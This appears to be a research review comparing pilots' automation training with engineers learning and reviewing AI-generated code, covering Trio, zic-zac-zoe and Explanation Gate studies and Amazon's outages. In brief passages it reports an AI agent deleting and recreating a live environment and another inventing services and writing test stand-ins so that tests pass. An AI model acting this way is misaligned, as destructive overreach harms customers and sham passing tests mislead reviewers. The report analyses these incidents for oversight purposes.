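Only five of the 19 plans specifically mentioned monitoring, though eight of the nine airlines covered it in crew resource management, the training in teamwork and decision-making that US airlines give their crews. The auditors thought this insufficient. A group of monitoring specialists had found that such courses often taught crews how to divide up work but gave little guidance on how to divide their attention. The FAA's inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring except by listening for call-outs.

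The auditors suggested more direct tests, such as measuring whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. Planting a known flaw in AI-generated work tests an engineer in much the same way. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties more clearly but rejected metrics as the basis for training. The auditors replied that airlines needed measurable tasks to evaluate pilots, and left the recommendation open.

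The nine airlines' checks on manual flying were also weak. None specified how much of its initial simulator training pilots had to fly by hand, and only two analysed flight data to see how often crews used the autopilot. One pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf said that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can". This reduces the chance of an error during a graded exercise, but an evaluator who allows it learns little about how well they fly by hand.

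Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The policy looked compatible with the FAA's advice, but senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Similarly, engineers might rarely work without AI if a policy allows it only "when the schedule permits".

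The auditors' sample was small, and the FAA pointed out that a 2013 rule would soon add manual exercises to pilots' training. The FAA has since revised its guidance, so the figures describe conditions a decade ago. At that time, the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 notice had led airlines to allow more manual flying. It drew up a questionnaire, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask operators how they had responded to the 2017 notice.

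### Compulsory practice in the simulator

Regulators require pilots to fly by hand in the simulator. A 2013 rule, which gave US airlines until 2019 to comply, introduced training in preventing and recovering from upsets, conditions that may lead to loss of control. Pilots must also practise recovering from full stalls and bounced landings, flying slowly by hand, and flying manual departures and arrivals. They must also train for the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the events leading to the crash of Air France flight 447.

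Two earlier US crashes influenced this training. Ice on the wings made an American Eagle aircraft roll without any command from the crew, and a Colgan Air crew let their aircraft stall. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that neither crew was prepared to recognise, prevent and recover from an upset that probably took them by surprise. After the Colgan crash, US accident investigators asked the FAA to set minimum standards for how accurately simulators represent a stall. A pilot who practises in an unrealistic simulator could learn a recovery that does not work in the aircraft.

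A session that pilots must pass is both a process control and a form of training, as is an oral defence of code. The FAA also requires airlines to track remedial training for pilots who perform poorly. Passing shows that a pilot can handle an emergency under test conditions, which at airlines have often been predictable.

Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether skills rehearsed in this way carry over to less predictable conditions. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their simulator study of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, who faced abnormal events both in the scripted form familiar from airline training and in less predictable conditions closer to those of a real flight. The pilots responded as trained when an event arrived in its usual form, but less well when it came unannounced. The experimenters recommended switching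 off automation during training so that pilots learn to identify abnormal situations without its alerts.

The same pilots faced both versions, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the gap. They knew the responses but had trouble recognising when to use them. Similarly, an engineer might do well on a course in which every exercise contains a fault and still miss a fault in ordinary AI-generated work.

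In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that many manual-flying exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests, for example, a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. Testing only the last few miles, when the aircraft is already set up to land, mainly measures physical control. The longer exercise also tests whether the pilot can plan the approach and manage speed and height while dealing with interruptions.

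### Practising with surprises

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested whether less predictable practice would help (*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, 2018). Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. All practised handling engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs, with about half an hour of flying in total.

Ten pilots had predictable practice. Before each set of runs, they learned what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same kinds of failure in succession. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and found out what it was after the first run of each pair. Their practice also mixed the types of failure and varied details such as the timing, the wind and the side affected.

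The main test combined the failures in a new way. Shortly before take-off the right engine began to lose power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The remaining engine then tended to turn and roll the aircraft, and at low speed the pilot could no longer counteract this with the controls. To land safely, a pilot could keep the speed up or descend steeply with little power. Reducing power on the remaining engine also helped. No one had practised this landing, so the pilots had to work out how to do it from what they had learned about uneven thrust.

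| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage flown with helpful uneven throttle settings | 46% | 18% |
| How well pilots said they understood the failures (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

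If the type of practice made no difference, the chance of so large a gap in successful landings would be about 1 in 180 by an exact test. Better hand-flying probably does not explain the gap, because the groups did not differ significantly on a separate test of manual skill before or after the practice. Assignment was not entirely random, because the experimenters moved two instructors and one pilot with extensive experience of light twin-engined aircraft into the predictable group to balance the two. This should not have favoured the other group.

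Landman and colleagues think the unpredictable runs gave pilots a better grasp of how thrust, speed and control inputs interact, because the pilots had to work out what was happening. Another test, in which the pilots faced a false airspeed reading that their practice had not covered, suggests a limit to the benefit. Pilots who had trained with unpredictable runs took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault, and the others took 136. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine usable results in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Surprise training may therefore teach people to apply particular principles in new situations without making them better at finding faults in general. This is a reason to vary the faults in engineers' exercises and to include the kinds that their AI tools produce.

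During practice, pilots in the unpredictable group generally took longer to name the failures than those who knew what was coming. An instructor who judged the two courses by performance in practice might well have chosen the predictable one, even though the unpredictable one was better.

The pilots took the final tests soon after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage would last. It also did not test whether practice restores lost skills, because the pilots were learning to handle an unfamiliar aircraft and nobody had first established that they had lost any skill.

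### Practice, monitoring and the accident record

A manual-flying rule is a process control that works by giving pilots practice. A monitoring duty also regulates how crews work, but it relies on pilots who can already recognise a problem, even if attentive monitoring helps to keep them in practice. When both pilots have lost that ability, a crew with one pilot assigned to monitor can report a known deviation but cannot explain an unfamiliar one. On Flight 447, neither the second pilot nor a loud stall warning led the crew to the right diagnosis.

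Manual flying gives pilots practice only in what happens on ordinary flights. Instruments seldom fail, so a pilot can fly many approaches by hand without having to decide which of two readings is false. Engineers may gain more from an equivalent rule on working without AI, because programmers who write their own code soon have mistakes to find, and so practise diagnosing faults as well as writing code. However, their own mistakes may be easier to recognise than a plausible error from an AI tool.

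Neither approach has strong evidence that it reduces accidents. The FAA bases its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents in which crews managed the flight path badly. Such studies can identify a weakness without showing that the proposed remedy works. In 1994, US accident investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents (84%). That makes monitoring a sensible target, but the figure would be more informative if compared with the rate of similar errors on flights that landed safely. Petitt (2018) argues in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* that no quantitative data support the need for better training if safety is measured by the absence of accidents. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that a formal meta-analysis of the research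 was not possible.

One reason is that accidents are rare. Suppose a country's airlines had five loss-of-control accidents in the decade before a new training rule and two in the decade after. If the rule had no effect and the amount of flying stayed the same, chance would still split seven accidents at least that favourably 23% of the time. A real improvement in training could go undetected for many years, especially while aircraft design and air traffic control were also changing.

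Researchers therefore rely on simulators, where they can create as many emergencies as they need. The best evidence here for any remedy is the improvement Landman and colleagues got by changing how pilots trained. No comparable experiment in these sources has some airline crews fly manually on a regular basis while others keep using automation, and then tests both groups on unexpected faults.

Software firms are better placed to run such a comparison. A large team may make thousands of changes a year, and managers can plant harmless faults in test copies of the code. They could have some teams work without AI for part of each week, give others unannounced fault-finding exercises, and compare how many planted faults each group finds several months later.

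## Software engineers who learn with an AI assistant, and teaching that preserves understanding

Unlike the pilots in the Boeing 747 study, programmers who use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar tool may never learn to do the work by hand. Researchers can test this more easily than they can test pilots, by having some programmers learn with AI and others without, then having everyone work without it. Several groups published such trials in 2026, and a few also tested teaching methods that might protect understanding.

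### Learning a new library with a chatbot

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that helps a program do several things at once, such as keeping a clock running while it waits for data. All had used Python for more than a year and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen did the research as a fellow, calls the participants "mostly junior" in its summary, but by the paper's figures, 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience.

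Everyone received instructions, starter code and access to web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code, a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Afterwards, everyone took, without AI, a 14-question quiz worth 27 points.

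The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic gives an average of 67% for those who coded by hand, but its chart shows about 65%. The paper reports the difference as 4.15 points, or 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of the quiz's 27 points. The effect size was d = 0.738 (p = 0.010), so the averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a random hand-coder would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few people. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2, a small effect, to 1.3, a very large one.

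Using AI saved little time. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the hand-coders about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). These averages may understate the saving, because four of the 26 hand-coders ran out of time on the second task while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were clearly faster. The hand-coders there had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers gave everybody syntax hints in the main trial. Much of the time saved in the pilot may therefore have come from AI handling details unrelated to Trio.

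The pilots also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI. In the first two, run on a different recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of those who were supposed to work without AI used it even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked screen recordings. An employer who sets aside hours for practice without AI may need a similar check.

### What the quiz says about evaluation ability

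The quiz had three kinds of question, each covering part of what an engineer needs to evaluate AI-generated code. For debugging questions, participants had to identify an error in a piece of code and its cause. For code-reading questions, they had to explain what the code does, which an engineer must know before judging whether it does the right thing. Conceptual questions covered the principles behind the Trio library. An engineer who doesn't understand these may approve a program that runs correctly now but uses the library in a way that will cause trouble later. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a quick search.

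A quiz is still easier than a real review in one respect, because people who are asked about an error know there is one to find, just as pilots in a rehearsed emergency know what to expect.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on code reading. This result is tentative but worth following up. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown in advance, and splitting 14 questions three ways left only a handful of each kind. The result fits what happened during the tasks, where the median hand-coder ran into three errors and the median AI user ran into one. Of the 12 people who ran into no errors, ten had AI.

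People learned about Trio by fixing some of those errors. For instance, Python issues a warning when a program sets up a background task but never waits for it to finish. To fix this, a programmer has to work out how Trio starts tasks and waits for them, which was also on the quiz. Bainbridge thought that plant operators learn a process in a similar way, by acting on it and seeing what happens. But the experimenters did not control how many errors people met, so the trial cannot separate the effect of errors from the effect of spending more time writing code.

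### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
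| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the hand-coders, and the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33%. These averages don't prove that asking for explanations keeps people learning, but they suggest it might, which would be a reason to train engineers to ask for them. The seven who asked only about concepts seem to be especially good models, because they were also faster than everyone except those who delegated the whole job.

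Such training would have to teach engineers to do more than ask for an explanation once. Of the 25 AI users with a usable recording, 21 did that, so at least eight of the 12 low scorers must have done it too. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it did not help either, since both groups scored about the same.

However, the participants chose these habits themselves, and people who are curious or already know more about the subject may both ask better questions and do better in a quiz. For example, if the 12 high scorers would have averaged 86% without AI and the 12 low scorers 50%, then AI lowered each half's average by 17 points, and asking questions protected nobody. These figures are invented, but they fit the trial's results as well as the hopeful reading does. The random assignment shows that access to AI lowered scores on average, but not whose scores fell. Anthropic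 makes no causal claim for the six patterns. To test whether the habits help, researchers would have to randomly assign some AI users to ask only about concepts, and compare them with others who may use AI as they like.

The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, and a third who scored 40% would have brought it down to 71%.

The trial has other limits. It covered one library, and participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, so it did not measure whether a programmer who learns Trio poorly on the first day catches up by the third project or keeps delegating and falls further behind. Participants received a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio, so they had less reason to learn it than an employee would. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared, and participants used it through a chat window, whereas today's coding agents edit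 the files themselves. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm because their users have even less to do.

### When an agent edits the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build zic-zac-zoe, a web version of tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students worked with an agent that edited their files, summarised what it had done and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The study had no group without AI because the researchers expected students in such a group to use it secretly.

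After working for up to 50 minutes, the students answered 12 questions about their own program, mostly from memory. They had to say, for example, which functions it contained, what a certain part was for, and how the game would behave if a line changed. They then had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but understood it less well (d above 0.8, p below 0.002). This resembles the Trio result, but here the comparison group also had some AI, so d does not measure the full effect of using it. The questions here were also narrower, testing whether students understood a particular program rather than whether they had a skill they could apply to the next one.

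The agent users did no worse than the others at adding features, and perhaps slightly better. But they had started from more accurate programs, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the agent users did worse. This adjustment likely makes the agent look more harmful than it is, because weak and strong students alike submitted accurate programs with the agent, while mainly strong students did so with the chatbot. A chatbot user is therefore likely to be a better programmer than an agent user with an equally accurate program. The researchers also adjusted for scores on a short web programming test taken beforehand, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

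In the same test, students who knew more about web programming understood their programs better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. They also built more accurate games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent built an accurate game, so a manager or teacher who looked only at those games could not have picked out the stronger students.

Balepur and colleagues also compared agent users by how they reviewed the agent's changes. Seven students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, while six who let changes through automatically scored 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the earlier test, so some of the gap probably reflects what they already knew. Despite that advantage, they scored below the chatbot group's average. If that result holds up, people understand code less well when they carefully review an agent's changes than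 when they write it themselves, which matters for firms that hope review alone will maintain their engineers' skills.

Agent users also understood more when their program was shorter and, surprisingly, when it had fewer comments. Asking an agent for simple code takes no extra effort, but the idea that it would improve understanding is at most a guess worth testing, because the finding comes from 27 people and code length was not randomly assigned.

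### Giving up sooner

Finding a fault takes patience as well as knowledge. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people give up sooner after working with AI. Participants from an online research platform worked on fractions and reading comprehension instead of code. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

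| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could qualify by copying its answers. In the second trial, they screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone could use the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

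A six-point difference after a quarter of an hour could still matter if the effect builds up over months of daily use, but Liu and colleagues did not test that or how long the effect lasts. Participants had just lost a tool that gave instant answers, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance. An engineer whose own program has stopped working has stronger reasons to keep trying. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) as evidence of a longer-lasting effect. In that trial, undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework retained less afterwards.

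The second fractions trial also shows that comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be badly misleading. Afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI. Another 37 people in the AI group said they had not used it at all, and they solved 89%. That was 12 points better than the comparison group, though neither had used AI, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in 100 trials. Evidently the people who ignored the AI were more able or more determined to begin with, although this had not shown up in the three easy problems at the start. A similar difference could explain the good results of those who asked for hints, and of the programmers who asked about concepts while learning Trio.

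### Tutors that hold back the answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing for themselves what kind of help learners get. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did so in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a PNAS study of high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, students with the AI later did worse on their own, but a version that guided them towards the answer as a tutor would avoided part of this harm.

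The result supports the idea that how an assistant helps matters, and it is stronger evidence than sorting users by habit can provide. It shows only that the tutor did less damage than the ordinary chatbot, not that a tutor beats practice without AI. The students were also learning school mathematics from scratch, whereas an experienced engineer learning a new library has more knowledge to build on and usually a deadline.

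Software companies already offer something similar in ChatGPT's Study Mode and in the Learning and Explanatory modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Shen and Tamkin mention these modes as an option but did not test them.

Liu and colleagues doubt that a tutor mode would help much, because engineers would still be tempted to get the answer from an unrestricted assistant. In the zic-zac-zoe study, students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, but still said they would prefer the agent for their next task. One student who had used the chatbot agreed that it was good for learning but asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the program. Most students liked the idea of switching between the two, which suggests that a firm might do better to reserve the tutor for unfamiliar work than to require it for everything.

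### Explaining code before using it

Another approach lets the AI write the code but holds it back until the programmer can explain it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this with 78 novices, mostly students and the rest recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience of React, the framework they had to use. One group coded by hand, another had unrestricted help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a third had the same help but had to pass an "Explanation Gate".

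The gate was an add-on to the code editor. Whenever two or more lines appeared in a file at once, the add-on treated them as AI-written and opened a window that blocked further work. The participant then had to explain in their own words why the code worked. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Merely repeating what the code did earned a 1. To pass, participants needed a 3, which meant explaining how the parts interacted. If they fell short, the model asked two or three guiding questions without giving away the answer, and they tried again.

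Both AI groups produced more working features than the group that coded by hand, and the gate made no detectable difference to how much they built (p = 0.64). All participants then had 30 minutes to do maintenance on a program without AI help. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had gone through the gate.

This is the most useful result here for an employer, because the comparison does not depend on habits that the participants chose. The participants wrote real programs, and the outcome was whether they could work on code unaided. The gate also appears to have caused little loss of output, though a moderate loss could easily go undetected in groups of about 26.

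However, this was a single experiment on beginners, run by one researcher at a company, and the maintenance task came in the same two-hour session. The gate combined an enforced pause, an explanation and feedback from a model, so nobody knows which of these helped. An employer who adopts only the written explanation may not get the same benefit. To protect privacy, the add-on recorded the length of each explanation but not its text, so nobody can check how good the explanations were or whether participants had another AI write some of them. Engineers at work would be strongly tempted to do that, because they have deadlines and the gate would delay them.

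Sankaranarayanan also found that participants who did well with unrestricted AI tended to treat it as a consultant rather than a contractor. This agrees with the pattern in the Trio recordings and has the same weakness, because those participants chose how to work.

The gate is incomplete as a process control because it tests only whether programmers can explain the code, and they may correctly explain code that does the wrong thing. A model grading the explanation may also accept one that is fluent but wrong. Most of the benefit in this experiment came later, in what people could do without AI, so the gate is better regarded as training that a control makes compulsory.

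### Ideas that still need a trial

Ed Frederici recommends an oral defence of AI-generated code, which resembles the Explanation Gate with a colleague in place of the model. A colleague can ask follow-up questions that would expose an explanation the engineer is repeating without understanding. But this takes a second person's time, and that person must understand the code well enough to judge the answers. IT Brew reports this as Frederici's advice, without any test of whether it works.

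Some open-source projects have rules about AI-generated contributions, but these are meant to help maintainers rather than to teach contributors. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to the Linux kernel must label work that AI helped to write. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions, meaning code that the contributor has run but not read. Labels show maintainers which code to check closely, and a ban may spare them some bad code. Neither rule, as the review describes it, requires contributors to explain what they submit.

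*Agents That Teach* describes SHIELD, a prototype from Accenture's research laboratory that tries to teach developers without interrupting them. The coding agent records every change along with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other AI agents compare this record with a map of what the developer already seems to know, and pick out ideas that may be new. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to fix a system that resends failed payment messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the system wait longer after each failure and adds a little randomness to the delay. SHIELD then queues a question about the reason for this change. If the answer reveals a gap, the developer gets a short lesson and a later check of whether they learned it.

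Developers can answer these questions whenever they like. This makes SHIELD much less disruptive than a gate, but busy developers can leave the queue unread, and those who most need the lessons may be the most likely to do so. Researchers could test this by giving some developers the queue, others a gate and others neither, then testing all of them without AI a few weeks later. The only evidence Accenture has reported so far is favourable reactions to internal demonstrations, but the company says it plans user studies.

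*Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes that anyone new to a body of code, however senior, should work through it by hand before using AI to generate new code within it. The Trio trial gives some support for including senior staff, because hand-coders scored higher than AI users at every level of experience. The paper also suggests that organisations label each measure according to whether it builds understanding or only limits the damage when understanding is missing. A firm could then see whether it had many checks on its code but no training.

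All these methods assume that the learner has some work to learn from. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates about to enter the profession. They concluded that senior engineers working with AI now do the minor bug fixes and routine programming that juniors used to do. Because the study included no working juniors and drew all 14 people from Yu and Moon's own networks, it suggests how the problem might arise but not how common it is. If Yu and Moon are right, a firm that wants tutors and gates to help its juniors must first set aside some of these small tasks for them.

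### What engineers report about their own skills

The trials mostly concern people learning something new. The 2026 evidence on engineers who already know their trade is largely self-reported. IT Brew cites the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 59% of developers said they sometimes avoid AI on purpose at work or school. Fear of losing job skills, at 17%, was one of the main reasons.

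For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, researchers asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming with and without AI between June and September 2026. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that they had control over the design of their code fell from 4.5 without AI to 3.4 with it. Agreement that they lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do rose from about 2.9 to 3.7. They also discussed technical problems with colleagues less often, so they lost another way to learn from each other.

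People with at least five years' experience reported much larger changes than newer programmers. Most of the newer programmers had spent two years or less programming without AI and had little to compare it with, so the difference may not mean that AI alters experienced programmers' work more. For the same reason, this kind of survey is least informative about the people most likely never to have acquired the skill.

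These answers are some evidence of understanding. In the Trio trial, the hand-coders reported learning more than the AI users did, and they also scored higher on the quiz. The students' ratings of how well they understood their zic-zac-zoe programs also correlated with their test scores. People can apparently tell, at least shortly afterwards, when they have missed something.

A slow decline over several years is hard to notice, particularly when the work keeps getting done. Survey respondents have to remember how good they once were, and those who worry about AI may remember it differently from those who enjoy using it. Michels and colleagues found that even self-reports of productivity, which engineers might seem well placed to judge, often disagree with independent measurements. The surveys also recruited volunteers, partly through online developer forums, and these volunteers may hold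 stronger views about AI than most engineers. An engineer who reports feeling rusty might have lost a skill, be a little out of practice, or have less confidence.

The survey's result on bugs is hard to interpret. Respondents rated themselves almost the same at finding and fixing bugs with AI (4.0) as without it (4.2), although they used a debugger much less with AI. They may still be good at finding faults, or the AI may be finding them while the engineers take the credit. Nine other respondents, who had never programmed with AI, expected their bug-fixing to drop by 1.8 points if they did. They may be too pessimistic about AI, or its users may be overconfident. Finding out would have required giving both groups a faulty program to debug.

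## Mandatory review of AI-assisted code: Amazon and the studies of reviewers' load

The usual process control in software is code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the shared program. When AI-assisted work goes wrong, the quickest response is to require more review. Amazon did so after an outage in December 2025 and, according to press reports, again in March 2026. The company disputes much of that reporting.

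### Amazon's outages

The December outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours. The sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it set out to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee had called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

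In February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was user error in setting access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (permission to change the live system). Some other reports also list staff training among the safeguards, but neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's account mentions it. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS, though a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

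The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can delete something it should not when badly set permissions allow it to. Peer review of access is a fairly undemanding control. The second engineer has to decide whether a person or tool should have certain permissions, which is much easier than deciding whether a long piece of code is right.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a later Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting,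 and a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

The most widely repeated claim was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reported that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* both described the rule as in force, but they relied on the Financial Times and so do not confirm it independently.

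NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. If the rule covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was involved, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial, which concerned only engineers working with AI tools. Amazon has not confirmed this reading.

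The coverage therefore establishes that the outages happened, that Amazon now requires peer review for production access, and that an AI tool played some part in at least one of the March incidents. The senior sign-off rule and the role of AI in a wider pattern of outages are still disputed. None of the coverage shows whether extra review reduced outages. Most recently, in November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon's revised guidelines for engineers stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

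The case is also not evidence that Amazon's engineers had lost any skill. But the one incident that Amazon links to AI does involve the ability to evaluate AI output. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says no AI-written code was involved, so a rule about such code might not have applied. Someone who knew how the system currently worked might have recognised the advice as wrong. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which should prevent similar errors but won't help an engineer recognise other bad advice.

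### Finding a fault in code that nobody on the team wrote

A reviewer of human-written code can ask the author what a change is for and why it was written that way. Many of the developers whose writing Agarwal, Miller and colleagues analysed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that AI-generated code often has no author who could answer. The reviewer must first work out the intent from the original request and the surrounding code, then trace what the code does, which may differ from its description, and compare that with the intent. The reviewer must also look for what is missing, such as an unhandled case or a safety check that the code no longer makes.

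Two examples from *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* show how much a reviewer may need to know. In one, an AI-generated change made a program exit its user permission checks early, so it skipped most of them. Users with the right permissions would have noticed nothing. In the other, an agent made up external services, then wrote test stand-ins for them. Tests that rely on such stand-ins can pass even though the real program would have nothing to connect to. To catch this, a reviewer has to know which services the company uses, or be suspicious enough to look them up.

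Some developers in Agarwal and colleagues' material say they are less alert to problems when code looks clean and professional. Others treat AI-generated code like the work of an overconfident junior developer and read every line, which takes longer.

If the person submitting a change cannot explain it and most colleagues cannot follow it, a serious sign-off rule will send it to the few who understand it. One team in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* had 30 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) a day for six reviewers, or five each. At 45 minutes per review, a figure from one of the documents that Agarwal and colleagues quote, each reviewer would spend nearly four hours a day reviewing. If only two of the six could judge the changes properly, each would need more than 11 hours a day.

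The team could respond by reviewing less carefully, by letting people who do not understand the code sign off on it, or by submitting less code. Some developers in the same study describe teams that refuse to review pull requests of more than 500 lines, or that require authors to check their own work first and walk a colleague through it. These rules put some of the work back on the author, who may learn from it.

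### One company's reviewers under twice the load

The best measurements of this pressure come from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

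AI may not account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when and how much to use it, so even that figure is uncertain. The strain on reviewers is easier to measure:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
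| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviews with comments accounted for nearly all of the fall in human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

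The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their percentage, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were about 310 for every original 100, and 32% of those, or about 99, had no human review, which is about nine times as many. The number with a commented review also grew, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers as a group were doing more work than before.

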